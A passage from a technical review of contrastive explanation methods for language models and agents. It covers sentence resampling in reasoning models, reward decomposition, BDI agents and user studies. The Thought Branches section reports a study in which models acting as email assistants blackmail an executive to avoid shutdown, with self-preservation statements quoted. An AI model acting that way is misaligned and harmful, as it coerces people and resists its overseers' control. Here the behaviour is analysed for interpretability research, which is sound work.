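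DLIG uses the same foil at every step, but its attributions don't add up to the prompt's whole effect. Each step removes the prompt and leaves the partial text in place. If "jelpus" in the prompt led the model to write "tumpus" early on, and "tumpus" later settled the answer, the later steps would not credit "jelpus" for that indirect effect. Attribution did become less concentrated on the correct chain as the text filled in, possibly because the model relied increasingly on its own words, as in the pens example.

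The deletion tests of CAGE and VTRACE also do not show whether a chain of fact-and-foil explanations predicts what the model would do. A direct test would change an intermediate token to its foil. In the umbrella example, an experimenter could replace "grey" with "white", have the model regenerate the rest many times, and compare the change in the probability of "yes" with the change predicted from the chain. CAGE as it stands could not provide that prediction, because its scores are shares of a total of 1, and a share of 0.80 does not measure how far the probability would move.

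## Explaining a whole line of reasoning or course of action

An experimenter can test how one sentence affected a model's answer by going back to where that sentence began, having the model write something else, and letting it continue to an answer. This avoids adding up token scores because the model generates everything that follows the change.

### Resampling from a sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied this idea to reasoning models, which write out a long line of reasoning before they answer. For each sentence S, their method has four steps:

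1. Keep the text before S and have the model write the rest 100 times. Each of these continuations, or rollouts, begins with a replacement sentence T and ends in an answer.
2. Keep S as well and have the model write the rest another 100 times.
3. From the first set, discard the rollouts in which T means much the same as S.
4. Compare the final answers in the two sets.

The importance of S is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions of answers. If p′(a) is the probability of answer a without S and p(a) its probability with S, then

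importance(S) = sum over a of p′(a) × log [p′(a) / p(a)]

This is zero if the distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The foil is an average over all the sentences the model might have written at that point with a different meaning from the one it wrote.

One example shows why the third step matters. The model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It multiplied five digits by four and got 20, but the right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. Expected accuracy fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model proposed converting the number to decimal. When the model rewrote sentence 13, one of its replacements proposed the same conversion in other words and also led to the right answer. Treating that replacement as an alternative would understate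 the effect of proposing the conversion.

A second network compares the meanings by turning each sentence into a vector. Two sentences count as different if the similarity of their vectors is below 0.8, the median for all pairs of original and replacement. Because the threshold is the median, about half of all replacements count as different, even if many of them are close paraphrases.

Bogdan and colleagues used DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They chose ten problems from MATH that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt had higher importance on average than sentences that recalled a fact or carried out a calculation. A smaller Llama model showed the same pattern.

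An older test, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer at once, ranked calculations as most important. But once the model has settled on a plan, it usually does the calculation anyway, so replacing one line of the calculation changes little. The older test also missed the importance of sentence 13, because at that point the model had only proposed the conversion.

### Two checks inside the model

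Bogdan and colleagues compared these results with attention inside the network. They measured how much attention each sentence receives from sentences at least four places later, and found that some attention heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrate on a few sentences. The 16 most concentrated heads mostly favoured the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.45 for randomly chosen heads.

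To test whether receiver heads matter, they switched off 512 of the model's 1,920 heads and ran it on 32 problems. Accuracy fell from 64.1% to 27.7% when they switched off the most concentrated heads, and to 37.3% when they mainly switched off others from the same layers. With 256 heads switched off, the gap was smaller (48.8% against 52.7%). Receiver heads seem to matter somewhat more than other heads, but this doesn't show that the sentences they attend to most are the important ones.

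The other check blocks all attention to one sentence and measures how much the model's predictions for each later sentence change. Like CAGE, it leaves the later text unchanged, so it captures only direct effects. It also puts the model in a state that never occurred in training.

Both checks agree only loosely with resampling. Bogdan and colleagues used the rollouts to measure how much each sentence changes the probability that something similar to a given later sentence appears. These effects had an average rank correlation of 0.22 with attention from receiver heads and 0.20 with blocked attention. The correlation for blocked attention rose to 0.34 when the sentences were fewer than five places apart, where direct effects probably make up more of the total. The correlations were positive in nearly all of the 20 texts, but they are weak enough that the methods would often disagree about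 a particular sentence. For example, sentences that check earlier work attract a lot of attention from receiver heads but have little effect on the final answer.

### Whether the importance scores add up

The importance scores of a text's sentences do not add up to the total change in the answer, and their sum can be too large or too small. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the probability of the right one rises from 0.5 to 0.8 after one sentence and falls back to 0.5 after the next. Leaving the filter aside, the two sentences score 0.22 and 0.19, although together they leave the probability unchanged. If the probability instead rises to 0.8 and then to 0.9, the scores are 0.22 and 0.04, a total of 0.27, but a single step from 0.5 to 0.9 would score 0.51.

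Sampling error also inflates the sum, because a KL divergence is never negative and so chance differences can't cancel. With two possible answers and 100 rollouts on each side, a sentence that has no effect has an expected score of about 0.01. A text with 144 such sentences would have an expected total of about 1.4.

Signed changes in the probability of an answer do add up, by the telescoping sum described earlier, but only without the filter. Let V be the probability of the right answer after S, and V_diff its probability after a replacement with a different meaning. Let q be the share of replacements that differ in meaning. If the other replacements lead to the same results as S, the probability before the model writes the sentence is

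V_before = (1 − q) × V + q × V_diff

and therefore

V − V_before = q × (V − V_diff)

The left-hand side is the contribution that adds up over the text. The filtered comparison measures V − V_diff, which is 1/q times as large. If V is 0.8, V_diff is 0.3, and the model expresses the same idea nine times out of ten, the sentence contributes 0.05 to the telescoping sum, but the filtered difference is 0.5.

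Both numbers are correct. The 0.05 takes into account that the model would probably have expressed the idea anyway, whereas the 0.5 is the answer to "why this idea rather than a different one?" The filtered figure is closer to what a user wants to know, but it is less reliable when q is small. In this example, only about ten of the 100 rollouts would pass the filter, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates from so few vary a lot.

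The effects of one sentence on the next do not simply multiply along a chain either. One incorrect solution included a calculated difference of 89 (sentence 63), a remark that this seemed large (sentence 64), and a proposal to go through the steps again (sentence 65). Sentence 63 raised the probability of 64 by 0.24, and 64 raised the probability of 65 by 0.32. If 63 affected 65 only through 64 and the foils matched, it would raise the probability of 65 by 0.24 × 0.32 = 0.08, but the measured effect was 0.17. Sentence 63 may also make a recheck more likely in other ways, although with at most 100 rollouts on each side of the comparison, some of the gap could be chance.

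### When a removed sentence comes back

Removing a sentence S may have little effect because the model writes it again later. This resembles the case of the trainee assassin, whose shot made no difference to whether the victim died because a supervisor would have fired instead. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, handle this much as Hitchcock did, by keeping the backup from acting. They resample again whenever the removed idea reappears, and define the sentence's resilience as the number of interventions needed to keep it out. Their stricter importance score uses only rollouts in which nothing similar to S appears later.

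Macar and colleagues applied it to a scenario from earlier research in which a model works as a company's email assistant. The model learns from the emails that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose him. They took 20 texts that ended in blackmail from each of four models and generated 100 rollouts per sentence.

The original score was similar for every type of sentence. The stricter score was higher for planning sentences and close to zero (0.001 to 0.003) for statements of self-preservation such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". The self-preservation statements also stopped reappearing after only one to four interventions. Macar and colleagues suggest that these statements are closer to rationalisations than to causes, but their tests do not establish whether self-preservation influences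 the model internally.

The high score for plans is harder to interpret. A model that blackmails someone will nearly always state the plan first, so keeping every version of the plan out of the text nearly rules out the blackmail itself. Part of the difference between plans and self-preservation may therefore come from how the score works. The stricter score also measures something different, because its foil is a whole continuation without the idea instead of a single different sentence.

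Macar and colleagues also tested where the alternative should come from. They inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, for example by expressing doubt or raising ethical concerns. They wrote some of these sentences by hand, took some from other texts, and selected others from what the model produced at that point. The handwritten and borrowed sentences had little effect on the outcome, while the model's own sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. A handwritten sentence had no immediate effect on the text in 24.5% of blackmail cases, compared with 11.4% for the model's own. A foil that the model would not have written can therefore make a step look unimportant because the model ignores or corrects the insertion.

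The same approach can separate a prompt's indirect influence, through the reasoning it produces, from its direct influence. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. They selected 40 questions on which the hint worked, and for each, one line of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the first sentence of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint, then the first two, and so on, running 100 rollouts each time. The hinted answer usually became more likely gradually instead of jumping at one sentence, so no single sentence would have explained the answer well. Since the new prompt contained no hint, the increase must have come through the copied reasoning.

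In another experiment, Macar and colleagues used a signed score that does add up. Qwen3-8B had to decide whether to interview a job applicant, and the effect of a sentence was the probability of "yes" after it minus the probability before it, with no filter. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" was followed by a "no" 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier text had already determined the answer. They averaged these effects over groups of similar sentences and found, for instance, that describing the applicant as overqualified pushed the model towards "no".

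### Why one action rather than another

Reinforcement learning has a long-established way to estimate what follows an alternative. An agent's Q-value for an action is the total reward it can expect if it takes that action now and follows its usual policy afterwards, with later rewards counting for slightly less. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, split this number by type of reward. A program that lands a spacecraft, for example, might have separate Q-values for fuel, crashing and landing safely. For type c, the reward difference explanation of action a₁ rather than a₂ in state s is

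Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

The differences add up exactly to the difference between the two total Q-values. Replacing the foil a₂ with a₃ changes the explanation by Q_c(s, a₂) − Q_c(s, a₃), so the identity for attribution scores holds here too.

A list of ten or more reward types can overwhelm a reader, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a minimal sufficient explanation. Suppose a route planner prefers the motorway to a side road for these invented reasons:

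| Reward type | Advantage of the motorway |
|---|---|
| Time | +5 |
| Safety | +4 |
| Comfort | +1 |
| Fuel | −5.5 |
| Tolls | −0.5 |

The disadvantages total 6. The method keeps the smallest set of advantages that outweighs them, which is time and safety, totalling 9. It then keeps the smallest set of disadvantages that makes both advantages necessary. Without safety, the remaining advantage would be 5, so these disadvantages must total more than 5, and fuel alone does. The explanation is that the motorway is faster and safer, which outweighs the extra fuel. Unlike the full list, this selection can change abruptly if a small change in the numbers makes another reason necessary.

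The Q-values for the separate reward types must also be based on the same future actions. An earlier algorithm, HRA, trains each Q-value as if the agent will go on to maximise only that type of reward. In a small grid world with gold, treasure, a monster and cliffs, the HRA agent stopped directly below the treasure and walked into a wall until time ran out. Its Q-value for treasure was calculated as if it would fetch the treasure after hitting the wall, and its Q-value for gold as if it would go and get the gold. Moving up to the treasure would have ended the game, leaving no chance to get the gold. The total therefore combined rewards that no single course of action could produce, much as a sum over separate foils corresponds to no complete text.

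Juozapaitis and colleagues recommend an algorithm that avoids this by evaluating every reward type under the same overall policy. They prove that its separate Q-values converge to the correct ones when it stores them in a table. In the grid world, a neural-network version also came close to the true values.

In two user studies, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) found that splitting an agent's reward into components helped people identify its priorities more than a summary of its behaviour in decisive situations did (*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*). When two agents' priorities differed only slightly, the summary helped as well.

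### One different action or a different policy

A Q-value measures the expected reward if the agent takes the alternative action and then returns straight to its own policy. A user may instead be asking about a whole different course of action. Suppose a driver's usual policy is to take the motorway, which takes 60 minutes, and someone asks why she didn't take the coast road, which takes 75. If she turned onto the coast road and then followed her usual policy, she would turn round at once and arrive after 70 minutes. Counting one point per minute, the reward difference explanation would show only a 10-point advantage in time for the motorway. But driving the whole coast road would have lost 15 points for time and gained, say, 10 for scenery. The explanation leaves out the scenery, which was probably the reason for asking.

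In 2018, van der Waa and colleagues proposed instead deriving an alternative policy from the user's question and comparing its expected consequences with those of the agent's own policy. In the driving example, that comparison would include the scenery. The performance difference lemma connects the two approaches, since the difference in expected return between two policies is the sum of one-step comparisons along the alternative route. Turning onto the coast road loses 10 points and staying on it regains 5, which gives the correct overall loss of 5.

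The methods so far assume different things about what follows the alternative:

| Method | Alternative | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Thought Anchors | A different sentence that the model wrote | The model continues as usual |
| Stricter score in Thought Branches | A different sentence that the model wrote | The model continues, but without the removed idea |
| Reward difference explanation | A different action | The agent returns to its own policy |
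| Policy contrast | A different policy | The agent follows the alternative policy |

Comparing whole policies requires predicting where the alternative leads, perhaps through situations the agent has rarely met. People may still prefer explanations of whole policies. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a pilot study in which participants preferred contrastive explanations of the policy, but criticizes these explanations because they were not based on a causal model.

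### Agents with explicit goals

In *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, Winikoff (2026) explains the actions of belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents without predicting the future. A programmer gives such an agent a tree of goals, with the plans that can achieve each goal and the conditions under which each plan is available. To answer "why did you do X?", the program lists the goals above X in the tree, the conditions that allowed X, the options that were unavailable, and the options that ranked lower in the agent's preferences.

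Naming a foil shortens the explanation. The program leaves out the conditions for earlier actions and any goal that lies above both the action and the foil. It keeps the closest point where the two branches separate, because the agent made its choice there. In Winikoff's example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague, Ann, was not in her office and that the agent preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. The explanation of why it fetched its own card instead of a colleague's has only two, that its own card was available and that the agent preferred to use it.

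Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes each and compared the full and contrastive explanations for every action and every valid foil. Once the full explanation had more than ten parts, the median length of the contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same, however long the full explanation became. Because a contrastive explanation is a filtered version of the full one, it can't be longer, so the informative result is how much the difference in length grows.

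In the study with people, 161 participants responded and Winikoff analysed 104. He randomly assigned participants to receive full explanations, contrastive explanations or none, for three actions by a pancake-making robot and three by a search-and-rescue drone. At the end, everyone compared the full and contrastive versions directly. The results were mixed:

- **Preference:** participants preferred the contrastive version in two scenarios and the full version in two. The other two showed no significant preference.
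- **Quality and detail:** ratings did not differ significantly in any scenario.
- **Trust:** on a five-point scale, median trust in the robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones (p = 0.009). For the drone it was 3.67 and 3.17 (p = 0.042).
- **Understanding:** people who saw contrastive explanations felt they understood the system better in one scenario out of six (p = 0.041).
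- **Confidence that the system acted correctly:** this was higher with contrastive explanations in two scenarios out of six.

If the explanations made no difference to understanding, six independent tests would still produce at least one such result about a quarter of the time. The trust results are stronger, but Winikoff excluded 27 people whose answers to two sets of trust questions were inconsistent, so the selection of participants depended partly on the outcome. The systems behaved sensibly in every scenario, so the study can't show whether contrastive explanations would help people notice when a system should not be trusted.

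Winikoff says in the discussion that full explanations reduced trust compared with no explanation, but that difference was not statistically significant. Confidence that the system had acted correctly was significantly lower with full explanations than with none in two scenarios.

The wording of the explanations, given in the supplement to *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), suggests another reason for the drone result. In two scenarios the drone had agreed to deliver supplies, but the full explanation wrongly described its task as guiding a first responder. The contrastive explanations omitted that part. Some of the lower trust may therefore be due to this mistake rather than the explanation's length.

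Both scenarios in which people preferred the full explanation had unlikely foils. In one, the robot turned a pancake with a spatula. The foil was throwing the pancake, so the filter removed the fact that the first side was ready and left only the fact that the robot had a spatula. Winikoff suggests that participants had not thought of throwing it. In the other, a drone that had agreed to guide a rescuer flew to a charging station instead. The contrastive explanation was that it did this "instead of charging the battery" because it was not yet at the station. Most people would presumably wonder why it was not guiding the rescuer, and only the full explanation mentioned the reason, which was its low battery.

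Unlike neural networks, these agents have goals and conditions written into their programs, so their reasons can be stated exactly, and they have a tree that determines which foils are possible. A language model may write that it has a goal, but the experiments on self-preservation suggest that the statement may have little effect on what it does. Readers may still react the same way to explanations of neural networks, since they seem to dislike a short answer to a question they would not have asked.

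### Resampling compared with attribution graphs

Resampling takes a lot of computation. Sampling 100 continuations for each of the 144 sentences in a 4,208-token text requires about 14,400 continuations. If each is about as long as the text it replaces, the model has to generate roughly 30 million tokens to explain one answer. Macar and colleagues consider the method better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model as it runs. In the job-application experiment, they sampled only one continuation per sentence and averaged over many texts, which gives a reliable estimate for a type of sentence but not for a particular sentence.

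An attribution graph such as CAGE's needs no new text, only a set of scores for each generated token. That is about 4,200 sets for the same text, and with a gradient method each set takes roughly one backward pass. But the graph assumes that influences measured on a fixed text still hold when an earlier step changes, and that multiplying them along a path gives the indirect effect. The dog bite and boulder examples show how this can go wrong. Resampling makes neither assumption, because the model generates the later steps again after each change.

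Resampling requires a model whose answers vary, an outcome that a program can recognise, and a rule for deciding when two sentences mean the same thing. It shows what effect a sentence had, but not which words in the prompt led the model to write it. An attribution graph can suggest those words. Macar and colleagues expect to reduce the computation needed by choosing which positions to resample most. An attribution graph could help choose those positions, and the rollouts would then show whether the sentences it ranked highly affect the answer.

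## Tests of contrastive explanations against models and with people

An explanation can highlight the words a linguist would expect, identify the words that affect the model's output, or help someone make a better decision. It can do any one of these without the others, so each needs its own test.

### Agreement with grammatical evidence

For some grammatical choices, a researcher can say in advance which word ought to matter. In "Katherine can't help herself", the choice of "herself" over "himself" depends on "Katherine". Yin and Neubig wrote rules that find such words automatically in the minimal pairs of the BLiMP dataset. The rules select whatever a pronoun refers to, the subject of a verb, or the "this" or "these" before a noun. They then compared their three methods, each with and without a foil, on GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (2.7 billion). They describe 12 sets of pairs,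 but their table of results has 11.

They used three measures of agreement:

- **Dot product:** the sum of the scores that the explanation gives to the known evidence.
- **Probes needed:** how many other words a reader going down the ranking would check before reaching the evidence.
- **Mean reciprocal rank (MRR):** the average of 1 divided by the rank of the evidence. It is 1 if the evidence always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

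Ferrando and colleagues point out that the dot product favours the gradient norm, whose scores are never negative, and that the number of probes largely duplicates the MRR. The MRR is therefore the most informative of the three. Averaging the published MRR scores over the 11 sets gives these results, where random scores average 0.57 for both models:

| Method | GPT-2, no foil | GPT-2, with foil | GPT-Neo, no foil | GPT-Neo, with foil |
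|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Gradient × input | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Erasure | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

Specifying the foil raised every average, but mostly by small amounts. Random scores do well because the sentences are short, and several methods barely beat them. On GPT-Neo, contrastive gradient × input did no better than random scores, and it did worse than the non-contrastive version in 8 of the 11 sets.

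Yin and Neubig also found that the foil usually helped more when the evidence was further from the predicted word. On GPT-2, the foil improved the MRR of all three methods in each of the seven sets where the evidence was on average at least two tokens back. In the other four sets, the evidence was usually the word just before the predicted one, and the foil made the MRR worse in 10 of 12 comparisons.

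Part of this pattern arises because the ordinary methods tend to rank the preceding word first, whatever the question. For pairs such as "Phillip was lifting this mouse" and "Phillip was lifting this mice", gradient × input without a foil had an MRR of 0.98 on GPT-2. This is weak evidence that it detected the agreement between "this" and "mouse", because "this" is also the preceding word. With the foil, its MRR fell to 0.51. Contrastive erasure scored 0.35, below the 0.44 of random scores. "This" rules out "mice", so a contrastive explanation should have ranked it first if GPT-2 was following the agreement rule. Either the contrastive explanations were inaccurate or GPT-2 relied on something else, and the test doesn't show which. Contrastive erasure scored 0.76 on the same pairs with GPT-Neo.

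Yin and Neubig conclude that contrastive explanations are better at capturing decisions that need longer-range context. But even in the set where the evidence was most distant, it was on average just under four tokens away.

Ferrando and colleagues ran a similar test but dropped two datasets because many of the sentences resembled "Many people have", where "many" shows the number as clearly as "people" does but the rule counts only "people" as evidence. They added one dataset in which other nouns differ in number from the subject, and another of sentences like the one about John and Mary, which the model must complete with a name. Across six models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, their Logit and ALTI-Logit methods consistently ranked the evidence higher than the gradient and erasure methods did. ALTI-Logit did better than Logit when the evidence was far from the prediction. The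 results show which method agreed best with the grammar, but because every method used a foil, the comparison doesn't test whether the foil helped.

They also examined the cases in which GPT-2 XL gave the ungrammatical word a higher logit. The known evidence contributed less to the logit difference in those cases, so the scores are related to the model's mistakes. This relationship is partly arithmetical, because the contributions are parts of the logit difference, which is negative when the model is wrong.

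These are early results on small models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) uses BLiMP to trace a model's grammatical preferences to examples in its training data rather than words in its input. It scores training examples by their influence on the margin between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentence in each pair, giving less weight to pairs the model already gets right by a wide margin. It then removes training examples and measures the effect on held-out pairs.

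The grammar tests contain no such intervention. They measure whether an explanation is plausible, but a model may have learned something other than the rule. Eberle and colleagues found a clear example in classifiers they trained to identify people's occupations from short biographies. Gendered words were often among the five highest-scoring words for nurses and surgeons, especially with GPT-2, but people who annotated the same kind of text selected none. In the dataset, 91% of the nurses were women and 85% of the surgeons were men. An explanation that highlighted "she" could therefore be faithful to the classifier but would score lower on a test of agreement with human judgment.

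### Deletion tests and the foil

Deletion tests like those used on CAGE record how far the probability of the original output falls, which is the wrong quantity for a contrastive explanation. The barking example shows why, using the earlier invented scores and the 10,000 words like "Tuesday" that "from" rules out:

| Word removed | Probability of "barking" | Logit difference between "barking" and "crying" |
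|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 2.0 |
| "from" | 0.2% | 2.0 |
| "dog" | 48% | 0.2 |

A test based on the probability of "barking" would score an explanation that ranked "from" first above one that ranked "dog" first, even though "dog" is the right answer to "why barking rather than crying?". The test should therefore measure how far the logit difference between "barking" and "crying" falls.

Signed scores allow a further check, because removing a word with a negative score should increase the difference. An explanation that passed only the first check might identify influential words but not which output they favour.

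Deletion tests also favour explanations that come from deletion. If a test blanks out one word at a time and measures the logit difference, contrastive erasure will do at least as well as any other method, because its scores are those same measurements. A deletion test is informative about erasure only if it removes several words together or removes words differently than erasure does.

### Unnatural inputs

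Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise disrupts a model's normal operation. Removing words from a sentence could do the same. A large change in the output may therefore mean that the missing word was important, or only that the damaged text disrupted the model.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how unnatural altered sentences were to the model being explained. They used two versions of Gemma-2b, one fine-tuned for each classification task and one instruction-tuned for general use. An altered sentence counted as unnatural if it was less predictable to the model than 99% of the original sentences. On film reviews, replacing words with a marker for masked or unknown words made 93% to nearly 100% of the sentences unnatural to the instruction-tuned model. Deleting the words made 20% to 81% unnatural, depending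 on which explanation method had selected them. For the fine-tuned model, the figure never exceeded 2.3%, whatever the replacement. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh attribute the difference to fine-tuning, which makes a model less sensitive to such changes.

Their solution was to fill the gaps with fluent text, as MiCE does, using three other language models as editors. The test has four steps:

1. Explain the classifier's choice of one label over the label with the second-highest logit.
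2. Mask the 10% of tokens that the explanation ranks highest.
3. Give the editor the masked text and the foil label, and have it fill the gaps.
4. If the classifier's prediction has not changed, mask another 10% and try again, up to 50%.

The lower the percentage needed, the more faithful they consider the explanation. With the editors' text, only 1% to 11% of the film reviews were unnatural to the instruction-tuned model. The table shows the average percentage masked in 200 texts from each dataset, averaged here over the three editors.

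| Method, with foil | Film reviews, fine-tuned | News, fine-tuned | Film reviews, instruction-tuned | News, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5 | 44.0 | 41.2 | 44.5 |
| Erasure | 35.2 | 42.6 | 41.1 | 43.3 |
| Gradient × input | 41.0 | 43.3 | 43.2 | 43.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.1 | 44.8 | 44.7 | 43.2 |
| KernelSHAP | 45.0 | 44.9 | 43.7 | 42.9 |
| Random | 45.0 | 44.7 | 44.6 | 43.1 |

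The gradient norm and erasure clearly beat random selection on film reviews with the fine-tuned model. Most other results were close to those of random selection, and no method consistently beat it on news articles with the instruction-tuned model. A text whose label never changed counts as 50%, which makes the differences between methods smaller.

The poor results for Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values from random samples, may be partly due to how Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh added the foil. They scaled the fact's and the foil's scores to the same length before subtracting, so shared evidence no longer cancels. In the barking example, this gives "dog" 0.47 but "from" −0.16, as if "from" favoured "crying", although it supports both verbs equally. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also used only five points along the path for Integrated Gradients. Nguyen found large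 errors even with 50, though on a different type of model.

The gradient norm succeeds on this test even though it can't show which label a word favours. The editor works best when it is given the places where a change would most affect the prediction, and the gradient norm measures that sensitivity. A signed method instead scores words by how much they currently favour the fact, so a neutral word might score zero and still be the best place to insert "terrible". The test therefore suits counterfactual explanations better than contrastive ones.

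Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh found similar rankings of the methods whichever editor they used. With other kinds of replacement, the rankings were less consistent when the model was instruction-tuned. They acknowledge that an editor could change the prediction by exploiting a shortcut in the classifier. They also gave every method a foil, so their results don't show whether a foil makes an explanation more faithful.

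### Predicting which word the model chose

Yin and Neubig tested whether explanations helped people predict GPT-2's output, a property called simulatability. Ten graduate students in machine learning each worked on 10 of 20 pairs of easily confused words, such as "black" and "green" or "is" and "are". For each pair, they saw 40 sentences in a row, with one randomly chosen type of explanation or none, and said which of the two words GPT-2 was more likely to have predicted. GPT-2 was right in half of the sentences, so a participant who always picked the correct word would match its prediction only half the time.

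This gave 4,000 answers. The percentages are consistent with 800 answers for each condition.

| Explanation | All sentences | GPT-2 right | GPT-2 wrong | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 74.5% | 48.3% | n/a |
| Gradient × input, no foil | 64.0% | 78.3% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Gradient × input, with foil | 65.6% | 79.0% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure, no foil | 63.1% | 79.0% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
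| Erasure, with foil | 64.6% | 77.0% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

The foil improved accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points, or 12 to 13 more correct answers out of 800. This effect was at the threshold of significance (p = 0.050) in an analysis that allowed for differences between participants and between word pairs. The effect on perceived usefulness was stronger, mainly because participants found ordinary erasure unhelpful.

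Even with a contrastive explanation, participants predicted GPT-2's mistakes no better than chance, getting 209 of 400 right (52.3%). Such explanations would do little to help a developer understand why a model goes wrong. It is also uncertain where the foil helped, because the published statistical analysis reports a significant gain where GPT-2 was right, whereas the accuracies show the gain where it was wrong.

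The participants saw explanations of the choice they were trying to guess. A reader who sees "dog" marked as favouring the model's choice, and thinks "dog" suits "barking", can infer that the model chose "barking". Yin and Neubig considered this risk and judged that the explanations would not easily give the answer away. The study therefore measures how well people can interpret an explanation of an output, not whether explanations teach them to predict the model on new sentences without help.

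### Reversing a refusal of credit

In *Are Contrastive Explanations Useful?*, Forrest, Sripada and colleagues (2021) gave people a more practical task. A neural network trained on lending data had refused three applications, and participants recruited online had to change each record as little as possible to get the network to accept it. Some participants saw one or three altered records that the network would accept. The paper calls these contrastive explanations, but in the terms used here they are counterfactual explanations. Other participants saw how important each feature had been, as a bar chart or in words, and a control group saw only the record.

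| What participants saw | Total | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One altered record, from opt-aiNet | 30 | 63% |
| One altered record, from DiCE | 27 | 59% |
| Three altered records, from opt-aiNet | 30 | 67% |
| Three altered records, from DiCE | 30 | 63% |
| Importance of features, as a bar chart | 63 | 65% |
| Importance of features, in words | 60 | 63% |
| No explanation | 60 | 67% |

Opt-aiNet and DiCE are programs that search for altered records. None of the explanations had a significant effect on the success rate, even though anyone who copied an altered record would have succeeded. Forrest and colleagues suggest that people already knew how to make an application look better, for example by raising the income.

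The samples were too small to rule out a useful effect. With 30 answers in one group and 60 in the other, the difference between two success rates near 67% is uncertain by about 20 percentage points in either direction. Each participant saw three records and all the totals are multiples of three, so the totals may count answers instead of people. In that case, there were only about 100 participants and the uncertainty is probably greater.

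The altered records did seem to help people judge how much to change. Participants who saw them tended to produce applications that the network only just accepted, as the task required, while those with no explanation changed the records more than necessary. People also found three altered records more satisfying than one or none, with average ratings of about 4.3 out of 5 compared with 3.4 to 3.6. But the group with no explanation, though less satisfied, reversed just as many refusals.

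The network could only accept or refuse, so each decision had only one possible foil. The study therefore doesn't show whether people benefit from a well-chosen foil.

### Learning from a likely mistake

The largest of these studies varied the foil directly. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* reports an experiment in which people chose exercises for fictional characters. Participants answered 5 questions alone, then 14 with or without a program's help, then another 5 alone. Their answers to the last five, adjusted for their answers to the first five, measured how much they had learned. Buçinca and colleagues recruited 800 people and analysed the results of 628.

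| Condition | Correct afterwards, without help | Correct during the 14 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No program | 32% | 31% |
| Recommendation with an ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | not given here |
| Contrast with the participant's own choice | 43% | 57% |
| Contrast with the choice predicted for most people | 47% | 56% |

People learned significantly more from a contrast with the predicted choice than from an ordinary explanation (p = 0.02), a difference of about 0.4 correct answers out of five. The standardised effect was 0.35, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.11 to 0.60, so it could be anything from very small to moderate. These groups did not differ significantly in accuracy while the program was helping.

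Naming an alternative seems to have helped little by itself. With a random foil, people scored 41%, close to the 39% for an ordinary explanation. More of the benefit may have come from choosing an alternative that people were likely to favour, although the evidence for this is marginal (p = 0.09). This predicted foil was also always a wrong answer, so people who saw it learned that a popular choice was mistaken, which is useful for later questions.

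The group whose own choices served as the foils did not learn significantly more than the group with ordinary explanations, or significantly less than the group with predicted foils. This was unexpected, because a participant's own choice should have been the ideal foil, since it required no guessing. One reason may be that participants who had agreed with the program saw only an ordinary explanation.

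Comparisons with the control group, which had no program's help, are less reliable. Buçinca and colleagues excluded people who scored below 20% or repeatedly chose the same exercise, but only from the groups that had a program's help. This probably removed some inattentive participants from those groups and left similar people in the control group.

None of the explanations helped people notice the program's mistakes. When its recommendation was wrong, people followed it 58% of the time with an ordinary explanation, 58% with a predicted foil, 54% with a random one and 59% after making their own choice, and these differences were not significant. People who used the program answered 14% of the questions it got wrong correctly, compared with 29% for people who worked alone. The design made it hard for a predicted foil to help, because the foil was also wrong whenever the recommendation was.

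How competent people felt did not correlate with how much they had learned, so ratings of trust and understanding, such as those in Winikoff's study, are a poor substitute for measuring performance. The benefits also varied between people. Those who scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking got 52% right after seeing predicted foils, compared with 42% for those who scored low. The experiment did not test whether the learning lasted.

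An explanation in this experiment could be helpful without being faithful. Buçinca and colleagues simulated a program whose recommendations were right in about 71% of cases. To produce a mistake, they took the exercise that their model of human choices ranked highest. But they derived the reasons for every recommendation from a different model, based on an expert's judgments, and used GPT-4 to put them into words. The reasons given for a wrong recommendation had therefore played no part in selecting it. The experiment shows that a well-chosen contrast can teach people about exercise, but not whether it can tell them how a neural network works.

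### When contrastive and ordinary explanations agree

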